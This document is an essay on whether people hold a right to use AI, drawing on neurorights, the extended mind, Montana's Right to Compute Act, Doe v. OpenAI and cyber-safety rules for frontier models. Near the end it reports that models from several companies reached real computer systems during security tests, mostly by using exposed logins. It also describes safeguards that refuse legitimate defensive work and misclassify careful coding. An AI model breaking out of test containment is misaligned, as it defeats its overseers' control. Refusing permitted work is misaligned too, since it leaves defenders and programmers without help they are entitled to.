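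Defenders of neurorights have several replies. Ienca and Andorno anticipated the charge of inflation in 2017 and thought that their proposals could meet tests like Alston's. Cassinadri treats neurorights as moral rights and leaves open whether the law needs new ones. This avoids much of the objection, because a moral right can exist before a treaty declares it. Separate names for these rights can also help people identify what went wrong, since someone may violate a person's cognitive liberty without damaging their mental integrity. Bublitz accepts that lawyers sometimes have good reason to split a specific right from a general one. He and Cassinadri could therefore agree about how to treat a patient but disagree about what to write into a treaty.

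*Neurorights as Hohfeldian Privileges* argues that what is worth protecting in mental integrity and cognitive liberty is better understood as a privilege than as a novel human right. This would keep the list of human rights short, but a privilege alone would not protect a user from losing an AI system.

Bublitz still held this view in 2025. In *We don't need new neurorights, we should develop the ones we have*, an interview with the Open University of Catalonia (UOC), he called neurorights misguided and warned that they might protect people less well than existing rights do. He prefers to interpret freedom of thought and mental integrity for new technology, and he noted that UN bodies were already doing this. He would nonetheless ban interventions that alter or reveal people's thoughts without consent, except in extraordinary circumstances, and he suggested that severe interference might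 need to become a new criminal offence.

In the same interview, he said access to medical neurotechnology is a human rights issue because the UN's disability convention requires governments to promote accessible assistive technology. The convention may be more useful to some AI users than any neuroright. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so an AI system that replaced his notebook would be assistive technology whether or not it was part of his mind.

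### Three candidate rights

"A right to use AI" could mean at least three things, and some meet the tests better than others. One is a right not to have an integrated system taken away. Another is a liberty to run a model on one's own machine, which offers little protection unless others also have a duty not to interfere. The most ambitious is an entitlement to be given access to the best models.

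| Test | Keeping an integrated system | Running a model on one's own machine | Receiving access to the best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practicable for everyone | Yes, if others only have to leave it alone | Yes, if others only have to leave it alone | No |
| Paramount importance | For some users | Rarely | Rarely |
| Necessary for agency | For some users | Rarely | No |
| Precise | No | Mostly | No |
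| Likely to win wide agreement | No | Doubtful | No |
| Acceptable burden on others | Usually | Depends on the model | No |

Rita Leggett's implant shows how a right to keep an integrated system could pass the tests of importance and agency. Without the implant, she could no longer plan her days safely, whereas someone who loses a favourite proofreading assistant can still run their life. Cranston might object that only people with integrated systems could use the right, just as only employees could use a right to paid holidays. But everyone has the right to a fair trial, even though only people who face charges use it. Everyone could likewise have a right to keep an integrated system, since anyone might come to depend on one.

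This candidate right does worst on precision and agreement. A provider usually cannot tell whether an assistant is part of a customer's mind, and governments would have to endorse the extended mind thesis, which philosophers still dispute. Bublitz thinks the law should avoid rights to "eternally contested concepts" such as free will, and his advice applies here too. A drafter could avoid these problems by protecting any device that a person needs for basic mental functions. Such a right would be clearer and easier to accept, but it would no longer need the thesis, because it would protect cognitive supports as well as parts of the mind.

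The liberty to run a local model is easier to define, although "one's own machine" could mean anything from a laptop to a company's data centre. Its claim to importance is weak because most people can think and pursue their plans without it, and many could use a hosted model instead. A dissident whose government reads every message to hosted services has a stronger case, because a local model may be the only one they can use in private.

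Respecting this liberty usually places no burden on other people. But Tasioulas counts the effects of a proposed duty on everyone's interests, and a model that helps its user attack hospitals could seriously harm patients. The liberty therefore meets his test for some models but not others, which makes it hard to state as a human right, though easy enough to write into a law with exceptions.

A liberty to use AI may also disappoint people who win it, because it does not oblige anyone to provide the means. Solaiman (2025), in *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, distinguishes a model's availability from its accessibility. Anyone may be free to download an open-weight model, but someone without the right hardware or skills cannot use it.

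An entitlement to the best models would require others to supply a great deal. Help Net Security's *Should AI access be treated as a civil right across generations?* summarises a proposal for a civil right to AI. According to the proposal, phones alone could generate more than five trillion requests a minute at peak times if 30 percent of smartphones supported AI features and each user made up to 60 requests a second. Those assumptions are speculative, and the proposal uses them to argue for a more efficient network. But the best models are usually among the most expensive to run, so an entitlement to them resembles the right to the highest attainable standard of health care that Tasioulas doubts.

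The scope of the entitlement is also unclear. The best model for mathematics may not be the best for medical advice, and someone would have to decide how much use each person gets. If a developer has restricted the best model because it is dangerous, the entitlement would force the developer to supply it anyway.

Supporters could present wide access to good models as a goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Rights* describes "goalish" rights, which set high-priority goals and make someone responsible for gradual progress towards them. A government could sensibly adopt such a goal for AI, but a person refused a restricted model today could demand very little on that basis.

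### Reading an existing right in a new setting

A user can answer the charge of rights inflation by denying that they want a new right. If the right to mental integrity protects the mind, and an AI system is part of someone's mind, the right already protects that system. Tesink and colleagues made this point with their comparison to a land survey.

Bublitz wants scholars to start from existing rights and work out how they apply to new cases, so he can hardly object to that method here. He could still reject this application if he thought that the right protects only what is inside the head, but he could not reject it merely for adding to the list of rights.

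Theilen shows why the reply may not satisfy every critic. Residents near an airport can challenge noisy night flights under their right to private life, without anyone declaring a right to sleep well. No new right is added, but human rights law now covers aircraft noise. Some critics of rights inflation object to this kind of growth too. If rights lose value by covering too much, then broadening existing rights can devalue them just as adding new ones can.

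The right to mental integrity could lose value in this way. If courts accept that it covers phones and AI assistants, they will often hear good reasons to override it, for example in prisons and exam halls. Judges who are used to overriding it for a phone may become more willing to override it for a brain. To prevent this, courts would have to say openly that the right is much harder to override for the brain, similar to how Blitz separates the core of freedom of thought from its periphery.

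Theilen would rather set the inflation objection aside as formally empty, because it contains no criterion for telling which rights cause inflation, and people apply it according to which rights they already favour. Cranston, for example, used it against welfare rights. Theilen is right that the number of rights cannot settle whether to accept a particular one. But this does not refute the tests, because a claim that cannot be satisfied for everyone has a problem however few rights are recognised.

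Theilen also fears that the objection protects the powerful from demands for social change. With AI, powerful companies may themselves be making the demands. In *To get AI right, it should be a right*, Lehane (2025) calls for treating access to AI as a right, and he is head of policy at OpenAI, which sells that access. His argument may still be sound, but critics of new rights in this area are not necessarily defending the status quo.

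Interpreting existing rights covers the right to keep an integrated system best of the three candidates, provided that premises 1 and 2 are true. The same interpretation protects a local model if it is already part of its user's mind. Someone who wants to download a model for the first time must rely on other existing rights, such as property, free expression and the privacy of the home. These may protect much private use, but the usual exceptions apply.

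Existing rights can't be interpreted to include access to the best AI models. Rights against interference don't oblige anyone to supply a product. The nearest existing right is in Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which says that everyone may share in scientific advancement and its benefits. This is a good reason to spread the benefits of AI widely. But people can share in the benefits of medical research without receiving every new drug. A court that read Article 27 as entitling people to every developer's newest model would be creating a new duty, and critics of rights inflation would be right to object.

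### Access as a condition of taking part in society

People may have a better claim to AI if they cannot take part in society without it. Reslan, Malfacini and Chen (2026), in *Access to Generative AI*, observe that many technologies begin as luxuries for the wealthy and later become cheap and indispensable. They suggest that access changes from a privilege to a right once people cannot participate meaningfully in society without it, and ask whether generative AI may be following this path. This argument does not depend on where the mind ends. For example, a household without electricity is badly excluded from modern life, even though electricity is not part of anyone's mind.

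Lamentillo (2025), in *Make access to AI a human right*, openly proposes a new human right to "capable, safe AI". But she derives it from existing rights, such as those to education, work and expression, which she thinks people increasingly need AI to exercise. Tasioulas accepts this kind of derivation, as when we derive a right to food from a right to an adequate standard of living. Her proposal therefore depends less on novelty than its title suggests.

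*To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems* (Frazier, 2026) proposes that Congress guarantee every American a monthly allowance of tokens, the short pieces of text that AI companies use to measure usage. Frazier fears a country in which justice and opportunity go to whoever can buy the most tokens. The Treasury would buy tokens in bulk, and people could spend them with any certified provider. The money could come from a charge on the largest developers or from a fund that now supports broadband.

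Frazier illustrates the need with Maria, an imaginary restaurant owner in Texas. Her landlord's lawyer uses AI to draft an eviction notice, and her insurer uses it to deny a claim. She has only a free chatbot that stops after five exchanges. Frazier also cites a study by the Stanford law professor Julian Nyarko, in which law professors favored AI answers to complex legal questions over other law professors' 75 percent of the time.

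This is good evidence that AI could help Maria, but not that she is already excluded without it. A legal aid lawyer might help her as much. Frazier's warnings about health, schools and small businesses are mostly predictions. The case for a right will be much stronger if courts, employers and public offices begin to assume that everyone has an AI system. A fair test is whether someone without one can still apply for a job, see a doctor and answer a legal notice in time.

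Wheeler (2026) warns in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'* that falling token prices alone will not close this divide. Solaiman's distinction helps explain why, since a cheap model is of little use to someone if it works badly in their language or has no interface they can manage. A right based on participation would have to cover these needs too.

A right to basic access meets the inflation tests much better than a right to the best models. Basic access could be part of the minimum that Griffin thinks agents need, and it resembles the less demanding right to health care that Tasioulas accepts. Whether it is practical to provide it to everyone depends on its cost, which a government can limit by choosing the size of the allowance.

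The same reasoning explains why the right covers only basic access. People need what others ordinarily rely on, and hardly anyone ordinarily relies on a model that only approved organisations may use, so someone outside those organisations can take a full part in society without it. If approved firms gained an advantage so large that their competitors could not survive, the competitors would have a serious complaint about fairness. But a government could respond by approving more firms or regulating those already approved, without opening the model to everyone.

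Participation does not give people a claim to one particular system either. Under Frazier's plan, Maria could spend her allowance on any certified model. If a company retired her favourite, she could still use her tokens on another. Frazier's certification requirement and Lamentillo's word "safe" also allow for safety rules. A government could guarantee everyone a basic allowance and still refuse to certify a model it had good reason to consider dangerous.

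## What legislatures and courts have protected so far

Lawmakers and judges already protect some uses of computers, phones and online services, relying on property, free expression and privacy. None of these grounds requires a court to decide where a person's mind ends. Property rights mainly help people who own the machine, while free expression protections can also help people who rent access to a system or have never used it.

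### Strict scrutiny and proportionality

How much a right is worth in practice depends on what a government must show to override it. American courts uphold most economic regulation if it is reasonably related to a legitimate goal. They apply strict scrutiny, a much harder test, mainly to laws that burden a fundamental right or restrict speech because of its content. It has three steps:

1. The challenger shows that the law burdens a protected right.
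2. The government identifies a compelling interest, meaning one of the highest importance, and shows that the problem is real.
3. The government shows that the law is narrowly tailored, so that it restricts little more than it has to. Usually it must also show that no less restrictive measure would work as well.

Courts in Europe, Canada and many other places use proportionality, which divides the question differently:

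1. The restriction has a basis in law that is clear enough for people to follow.
2. It has a legitimate aim.
3. It is suitable, meaning that it helps to achieve the aim.
4. It is necessary, meaning that no milder measure would achieve the aim about as well.
5. Its benefits outweigh what the restricted people lose.

Suppose a city with blackouts bans residents from running AI models at home between 5 and 9 p.m. Keeping the power on may well be a compelling interest. But a limit on each household's electricity use would protect the grid without singling out AI, so the ban is not narrowly tailored. It fails the necessity step of proportionality for the same reason.

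Now suppose that only the ban would work, and that it would prevent a single ten-minute blackout a year. An American judge would probably decide that preventing so short a blackout is not a compelling interest. A judge applying proportionality would accept the aim as legitimate, then weigh the blackout against the evenings residents would lose over the year. Both judges would strike down the ban, but only the second would have to consider how much the residents lost. Proportionality therefore gives AI users a clearer opportunity to present evidence of how much they depend on a system.

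### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Montana was the first US state to write a test like strict scrutiny into a law about computing. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires government restrictions on people's ability to "privately own or make use of computational resources for lawful purposes" to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Governor Greg Gianforte signed the act on 16 April 2025, according to Lee and Castro in *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations*.

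The Act defines computational resources as any tools, "digital, analog, existing, or some other form", that facilitate tasks such as computing or storing information, and it lists machine learning among its examples. Read literally, the definition covers Otto's notebook, which is an analog tool for storing information, though legislators probably did not have paper in mind.

Montana's legislature based the right to compute on the property and free expression clauses of the state constitution, and did not mention thought, mental integrity or dependence on a tool. The Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) places the right in a chapter on state agency actions that affect private property. A Montanan who wants to run an open-weight model at home therefore does not have to show that the model is part of their mind, or even that they have used it before.

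The Act's reach is uncertain because its operative section describes restrictions on computing and then adds the words "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". The legislature may have meant that all such restrictions infringe those rights. But a court could read the clause as a condition, so that a user would first have to prove an infringement of property or expression. The Act would then add much less to what the constitution already protects. The legislature's findings support the broader reading, because they apply the same test to "any restrictions" on computing for lawful purposes.

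The word "lawful" also poses a problem, because if a use becomes unlawful as soon as a government forbids it, the government can defeat the right by forbidding the use. To avoid this, courts would have to ask whether the use would be lawful without the restriction being challenged.

The Act defines a compelling government interest as one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that less restrictive means cannot achieve. It gives four examples:

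- ensuring that critical infrastructure facilities controlled by AI develop a risk management policy
- addressing conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting individuals, especially minors, from people who knowingly distribute deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content
- preventing or ending nuisances caused by data centres

The definition of "interest" includes the test for milder measures, which courts normally treat as a separate step. The list does not mention weapons or cyberattacks, which matters for rules on the most powerful models, but the Act says the list is not complete. A court would probably find that preventing mass casualties is an interest of the highest order, but how it would treat emotional dependence on a chatbot is harder to predict.

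The Act also imposes one duty on people who use AI. When an AI system wholly or partly controls a critical infrastructure facility, the deployer must develop a reasonable risk management policy. In writing it, the deployer must consider a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A plan prepared under federal requirements satisfies this duty.

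This duty is light. The deployer doesn't have to write the policy until after deploying the system, and the Act sets no deadline. It applies only to systems that make or substantially influence a "consequential decision", a term the Act doesn't define. Lee and Castro write that the Act also requires a way for human operators to take control in an emergency, but the enacted text doesn't include this requirement.

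The Act binds the state, counties, cities and their agencies. It gives a user no claim against a company that retires a model or suspends an account, and it does not affect federal law. It protects use by a resource's "owner or invitees", so it might cover customers of a hosted assistant as people the owner has invited to use its servers. Because the Act is an ordinary statute, a later legislature can repeal it or pass a specific law that overrides it.

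Missoula County's one-year pause on data centres could have tested the Act. *Counties take different approaches to data center regulation* (Drew, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the county halted their building and expansion while it wrote new rules. The county was worried about noise, heat, air quality, water and energy. The Act lists preventing nuisances from data centres as a compelling interest, but a pause on every data centre, however quiet or efficient, looks broader than that interest requires. Drew describes no challenge under the Act.

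### The model bill and its fate in other states

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislators to adopt, offers a model *Right to Compute Act*. The model repeats most of Montana's text, including the four examples of a compelling interest, and leaves blanks for each state's constitutional provisions. It omits the duty to write a risk management policy for critical infrastructure, though a state that adopted the model unchanged could still justify imposing that duty.

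New Hampshire considered two measures. The first was a constitutional amendment providing that the right to use "computation resources shall not be infringed", with no stated exceptions. The House rejected it on 7 January 2026, according to LegiList's *CACR 6*. The second was an ordinary bill that resembled Montana's but added the right to privacy to the constitutional grounds, according to the New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB1124 (2026) Compare Changes* (2026). A House committee backed it 15 to 0, and the House passed it in March. The New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026) shows that the Senate sent it for further study on 14 May instead of passing it.

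Ohio's bill has also stalled. A House committee approved an amended version on 10 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*. In August, the Ohio House's *House Bill 392* page showed that the full House had still not passed it.

The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* differs from Montana's law in two ways. It protects people who develop and deploy AI systems as well as those who own and use them. It also binds state agencies and local governments but expressly exempts the General Assembly, which could restrict AI as freely as before. This makes the act closer to a rule about which part of government may regulate AI than to an individual right.

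Bills introduced in South Carolina and Virginia were not moving in late April 2026, according to the Local Solutions Support Center's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026). An Idaho bill would have barred state and local governments from disrupting the development, training or use of AI, and would have treated computation as a form of personal expression. It did not get out of committee, according to Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket*.

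Arizona did pass a narrower law in 2025. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* explains that the law stops local governments from restricting an individual's use of computing power at home. Its supporters mainly had cryptocurrency miners in mind, but it also covers someone running an open-weight model on a home computer. It does not stop the state from banning the model.

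### The dispute over right-to-compute laws

Barkley and Chinault, who work on technology policy at the Abundance Institute, defend these laws with the example of a family told that its home AI system is "too powerful to run without special approval". They want governments to punish harmful conduct rather than restrict computing power itself. They accept that existing rights may already imply a right to compute, but think lawmakers should state it explicitly because AI has become a target of regulation. Bublitz's objection to needless new rights has less force here, since legislators who pass a state statute do not claim to recognise a human right and can easily amend the statute later.

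Leslie Zellers of the Local Solutions Support Center, which campaigns against state laws that override local ones, thinks the right to compute should give way to "legitimate government reasons", such as protecting children or older people from scams. In Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* (2026), she argues that nobody has an absolute right to do anything and compares AI rules to bans on indoor smoking, which protect other people's health.

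Her point about absolute rights is strong against New Hampshire's failed amendment, which listed no exceptions, but weaker against Montana's Act, which allows restrictions. She and the Act's supporters disagree about the standard restrictions should meet, and "legitimate" reasons are much easier to find than compelling ones. Governments routinely regulate kitchens, cars and building sites for legitimate reasons, and it isn't obvious why a computer should get more protection than a kitchen. Supporters can answer that people use computers to speak and learn. That is a good reason to protect a chatbot conversation strictly, but a weak reason to apply the same test to a limit on a data centre's noise.

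Critics also worry that these laws will mainly help large corporations by limiting the power of states and cities to regulate AI projects, Gizmodo reports. Supporters have provided some evidence for this. In the Mountain States Policy Center's *Montana sets the pace with the Right to Compute Act*, Tanner Avery, who worked for the Act's passage, says it will help make Montana "a world-class destination for AI and Data Center investment". A law can attract investors and still protect a family's use of computers, but a legislature concerned only with families could have followed Arizona and protected people's use of computers at home.

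### Doe v. OpenAI

In April 2026, a California court dealt with a restriction on one person's use of an AI system. A woman suing as Jane Doe said that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to stalk her. Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) alleges that after months of heavy use, the man believed he had invented a cure for sleep apnea and would listen only to ChatGPT, which told him he was a "level 10 in sanity". It also alleges that ChatGPT produced dozens of false psychological reports about Doe, which he sent to her family, friends and business contacts.

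OpenAI's safety system deactivated his account in August 2025 for activity it classed as "Mass Casualty Weapons". The company upheld that decision on appeal, then reversed it the next day and apologised for the inconvenience. Doe reported him in November. OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but, she says, took no action that she could see. He later used ChatGPT to encode a death threat and sent it to her family.

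In January 2026, police arrested him on four felony counts, including communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him incompetent to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility. On 8 April, it ordered his release because the state had taken too long to transfer him there. Doe sued OpenAI the next day. She asked the court to make the company cut off his access, prevent him from opening new accounts and tell her if he tried to return. She also wanted OpenAI to warn other possible victims and hand over his chat logs.

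On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered that the man's accounts stay suspended until a hearing on 6 May. He also ordered OpenAI to give the chat logs to Doe's lawyers by 17 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI said it had already suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. Edelson PC replied in its application that OpenAI had suspended him before and then let him back in. The order prevented OpenAI from doing so again before the hearing.

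*Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access*, a post by the law professor Eugene Volokh on The Volokh Conspiracy, relays his research assistant's account of the hearing. OpenAI argued that barring the man from ChatGPT for every purpose, including looking up information, would be far too broad. It relied on *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state law that made it a crime for registered sex offenders to use social media sites open to children. Lester Packingham had broken the law by celebrating the dismissal of a traffic ticket on Facebook. The Court accepted that the state could forbid specific acts, such as contacting a child, but ruled that it could not cut people off from sites where they read the news, look for work and talk to others.

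The comparison only partly helps the user. North Carolina's law applied to thousands of people, whether or not they had ever misused a website. Judge Kahn's order covered one man, one company and about three weeks, after detailed allegations that he had used the service to threaten someone. But the order covered all his uses of ChatGPT, as OpenAI pointed out. He could still use another company's chatbot, which reduced both the burden on him and the protection for Doe.

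Volokh's main worry is procedural, because the man was not a party to the case and so could not defend his own freedom of speech. As far as Volokh knows, the judge did not discuss the man's speech rights. Volokh accepts that OpenAI could have closed the account on its own without raising a First Amendment problem, because the amendment limits only the government. He allows that an emergency order may be justifiable, especially when a court has found that the person committed a crime and is seriously mentally unwell. He asks whether a court could also order Google to cut off someone's Gmail account because they had used it for crime.

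If the allegations are true, this man is also a better candidate for an extended mind than most ChatGPT users. He consulted ChatGPT constantly, trusted it more than he trusted people, and spent months developing his ideas with it. He told OpenAI that access was "a matter of life or death". If ChatGPT was part of his mind, the suspension infringed his right to mental integrity. But there were unusually strong reasons to override that right, because his thinking with ChatGPT had produced threats against an identifiable woman. The thesis would strengthen his claim to a hearing much more than his claim to get the account back.

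The order to hand over the chat logs may have been more intrusive than the suspension. The running conversation is the part of an AI system most likely to belong to a user's mind, and a suspension leaves it private. Giving the logs to opposing lawyers exposes what the user was thinking, although Doe had a good reason to want to know whether he was planning to hurt her.

News outlets do not seem to have reported what the court decided at the hearing set for 6 May. The April order is weak precedent because it was a temporary measure in a trial court and nobody spoke for the person who lost access.

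### A right to receive what AI produces

OpenAI assumed in its argument that users have a right to the information ChatGPT gives them. American law has recognised a right to receive ideas since *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). Congress had told the post office to hold back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement because it burdened the addressees' freedom of speech, even though the senders were foreign. By similar reasoning, a user might have a right to receive a chatbot's answers even though the chatbot has no rights.

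Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. The company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway ruled that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the output was speech. She wrote that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". She let most of Garcia's claims proceed.

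These two parts of the ruling are in tension, because a right to receive speech means little if there is no speech to receive. People wrote the propaganda in *Lamont*, but no person chooses the words of a chatbot's answer. That is a reason to doubt that the answer is protected if free speech exists for speakers, but it matters less if free speech also exists to help listeners learn and form opinions. A tenant who asks a chatbot about an eviction notice can learn as much from the answer as from a pamphlet.

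The listener's argument needs a limit, because people also learn from thermometers, and nobody considers a temperature reading speech. A chatbot's answer is much closer to a pamphlet, because it is in language and can inform, persuade or mislead. The law could still regulate chatbot answers if courts treated them as speech, just as it can punish people for fraud and threats. But courts would have to examine rules about what chatbots may discuss far more closely than rules about defective appliances. Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed Judge Conway's reasoning.

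Users themselves have also sued over access to an app. Montana tried to ban TikTok in 2023, two years before it passed the Right to Compute Act. Montana Free Press' *The first-in-the-nation TikTok ban that wasn’t* (2026) reports that several Montana users and TikTok's Chinese owner sued on First Amendment and other grounds. Judge Donald Molloy blocked the ban in 2023, before it took effect, and closed the case in February 2026.

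In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that banned TikTok unless its owner sold it, although about 170 million Americans used the app. The Court assumed that the law restricted speech, but applied intermediate scrutiny because it accepted that Congress was worried about China collecting users' data, not about what people said. Courts might apply the same test if a government restricted an AI service for reasons unrelated to its answers. Such a restriction can be lawful even if many people rely on the service.

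The right to receive information is more explicit in international law. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds" through any media a person chooses. The text does not require the information to have a human author. States may restrict this freedom on the same terms as speech, so a user who relies on Article 19 can expect a proportionality test.

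Two cases at the European Court of Human Rights suggest how that test might apply to different AI users. In *Akdeniz v. Turkey* (2014), a man complained that Turkey had blocked two music-streaming sites over copyright. The court rejected his complaint without a full hearing, partly because he could easily listen to music in other ways. He and two other law academics later won *Cengiz and Others v. Turkey* (2015), which concerned a long block on YouTube. They used YouTube in their academic work and had no equivalent, and Turkish law did not allow a court to block an entire site over some of its content.

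The comparison gives legal support to Heinrichs's argument that losing part of the mind matters more when the person cannot replace it. Someone who uses a blocked chatbot to polish emails and can switch to another within the hour resembles the music listener, while a researcher whose work depends on a model with no equivalent resembles the academics. The academics also had to be active users, so someone who has never used a restricted model might find it harder to bring the same complaint.

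### Phones and privacy

Courts have come closest in privacy cases to describing a device as part of a person. *Riley v. California* (2014) began when San Diego police stopped David Riley for driving with expired registration tags and arrested him after finding guns in his car. They searched his phone without a warrant and found material that linked him to a gang and an earlier shooting. The state compared this to looking through a wallet, which police may do when they arrest someone. The Supreme Court, however, unanimously held that police generally need a warrant to search a phone's contents.

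Chief Justice John Roberts wrote jokingly that people carry phones so constantly that a visitor from Mars might take them for "an important feature of human anatomy". But his legal reasons were that a phone holds an enormous amount of information of many kinds, often going back years, and that together this information can reveal most of its owner's life. Those reasons would apply equally if a phone were only a place to store records, and they would also apply to a long history of conversations with a chatbot.

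*Riley* also protects less than a defender of extended minds would want. The police could still take the phone and keep it while they asked for a warrant, and the Court did not question that power. The ruling protected the privacy of what was on the phone but gave the owner no right to keep thinking with it. Otto would likewise lose the use of his notebook if the police locked it in a drawer, even if they never read it.

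No court appears to have based a ruling on the extended mind thesis. Chile's Supreme Court ruled on a related issue in 2023, after former senator Guido Girardi complained that an Emotiv headset had recorded his brain activity. Relying partly on an earlier constitutional amendment that protects brain activity and information drawn from it, the court ordered Emotiv to delete his data. The court did not have to consider whether the headset had become part of his mind, because the ruling protected information recorded from his brain.

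## What a right to use AI would change in safety rules for powerful models

Premise 4 is that nothing is weighty enough to justify the interference. Whether this is true of safety rules for powerful AI models depends on the rule and on the strength of the right.

A weak right works much like a proportionality test, so a restriction can stand if it does more good than harm and no milder measure would be enough. A strong right works more like strict scrutiny, and it also requires the government to give a user's loss more weight than an ordinary loss of the same size.

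The argument from the extended mind fails at premise 3 if a rule doesn't affect a system that someone already thinks with. People might still claim a right to use new systems by appealing to cognitive liberty, free expression or a law like Montana's, so it matters how each safety rule would fare under that broader right.

### Evidence of harm to others

Much of the current evidence concerns cyberattacks. In September 2026, Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that AI would help attackers more than defenders for the time being. Software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). By late November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-driven attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven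 attacks*).

Attackers use software that lets an AI model operate hacking tools by itself. Security teams originally used such software to test their own defences. It works faster than a human attacker, searches more thoroughly and costs little to run. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use one of these programs, Artex, which was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published in December, warns that progress in the most advanced models changes the risk for every organisation.

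But this evidence doesn't support every restriction equally. The NCSC said in November that attackers were relying on cheap open-weight models and on people who illegally resell access to hosted ones. A limit on what ordinary customers may ask a hosted model would miss many of these attackers. The agency also said the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. A critic of restrictions could conclude that governments already have a milder option in requiring organisations to secure their computers.

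But organisations have neglected that advice for years, and AI gives them less time to catch up. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in tests by the AI company Anthropic, its Mythos model took 31 minutes to write a working attack on a Windows flaw that was already public. Few organisations can patch every computer that quickly.

Restrictions also hurt the people who defend computers. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the same abilities help security teams find and fix flaws and help criminals exploit them, so the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work. A technician at a small hospital who asks whether an old server is vulnerable may get a refusal, while a criminal gets an answer from an open-weight model. Ordinary programmers also lose out when a safeguard misclassifies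 careful coding as an attack.

Giving everyone the same access would not help attackers and defenders equally, for reasons Chismon gives. An attacker can see at once whether an attack worked and usually loses little if it fails, so attacks are easy to automate. Defenders work on live systems and often cannot tell whether they have succeeded. A bad patch can shut down the business it was supposed to protect, so a person has to check each step.

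Finding flaws is also only part of securing software. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos to a small group of organisations that secure critical software, through Project Glasswing. They found many vulnerabilities, but Anthropic (2026) wrote in October that this had not yet reduced the risk enough. Together with Chismon's argument, this favours giving defenders access before everyone else.

### Rules for developers

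Some safety rules do not apply to users. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). According to Alston & Bird, these companies must report critical events, such as a security failure that causes more than $1 billion in property damage, and meet other safety obligations or face large penalties.

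Someone who runs a model at home has no duties under these provisions and loses nothing. Compliance may raise the price of a subscription slightly, but no plausible right protects people from that. The main risk to users is that an incident report might include their conversations. A company can usually leave out the user's name, and investigators who need it can ask a judge.

Testing before release delays a model that nobody outside the company has used, so it cannot interfere with an existing extension of a user's mind. Even a strong right to new systems would allow tests for serious dangers, though developers and users would have reason to object if officials took two years to review the results. A deadline for that review would largely solve this problem.

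Testing is also risky. Martin reports that during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems. Most got in by basic means, such as using exposed login details. A testing rule therefore has to cover how companies contain a model during the test, as well as what they test for.

Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model announced in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed data and practice exercises related to hacking but kept the model's general coding skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without these precautions. It still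 did better than its predecessor, so the precautions slowed the growth of its hacking ability but did not stop it.

This measure takes nothing from existing users, and people who want help writing ordinary software lose little. It also works better than refusals for open-weight models, because users cannot restore a missing skill by switching off a filter. Restoring it would take further training, which requires suitable data and expertise. If a law required developers to remove material, they might object that the government was deciding what a model may learn. Under a strong right to free expression, the law could cover only material useful mainly for attacks.

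### Vetted access, refusals and identity checks

Anthropic offers one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. OpenAI similarly lets only vetted researchers and partners use its models for cybersecurity without restrictions, Axios reports.

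Refusing someone access to Mythos takes nothing from their mind if they have never used it. They can also use Fable, which is the same model for most purposes. Vetted access is therefore easy to defend even against a strong right, as long as the criteria fit the danger. If a law admitted only large companies, an independent researcher with a record of finding serious flaws would have a good complaint. A strong right would also support giving rejected applicants reasons and a chance to appeal. Revoking someone's approval after a year of daily use is different, because by then Mythos may be part of their mind.

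The case for vetting can weaken over time. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that the limited release gave defenders a chance to fix vulnerabilities before models with similar abilities became widely available. Once criminals can download an equally capable model, denying a law-abiding programmer access to Mythos protects hardly anyone. Whoever sets the vetting criteria should therefore review them regularly.

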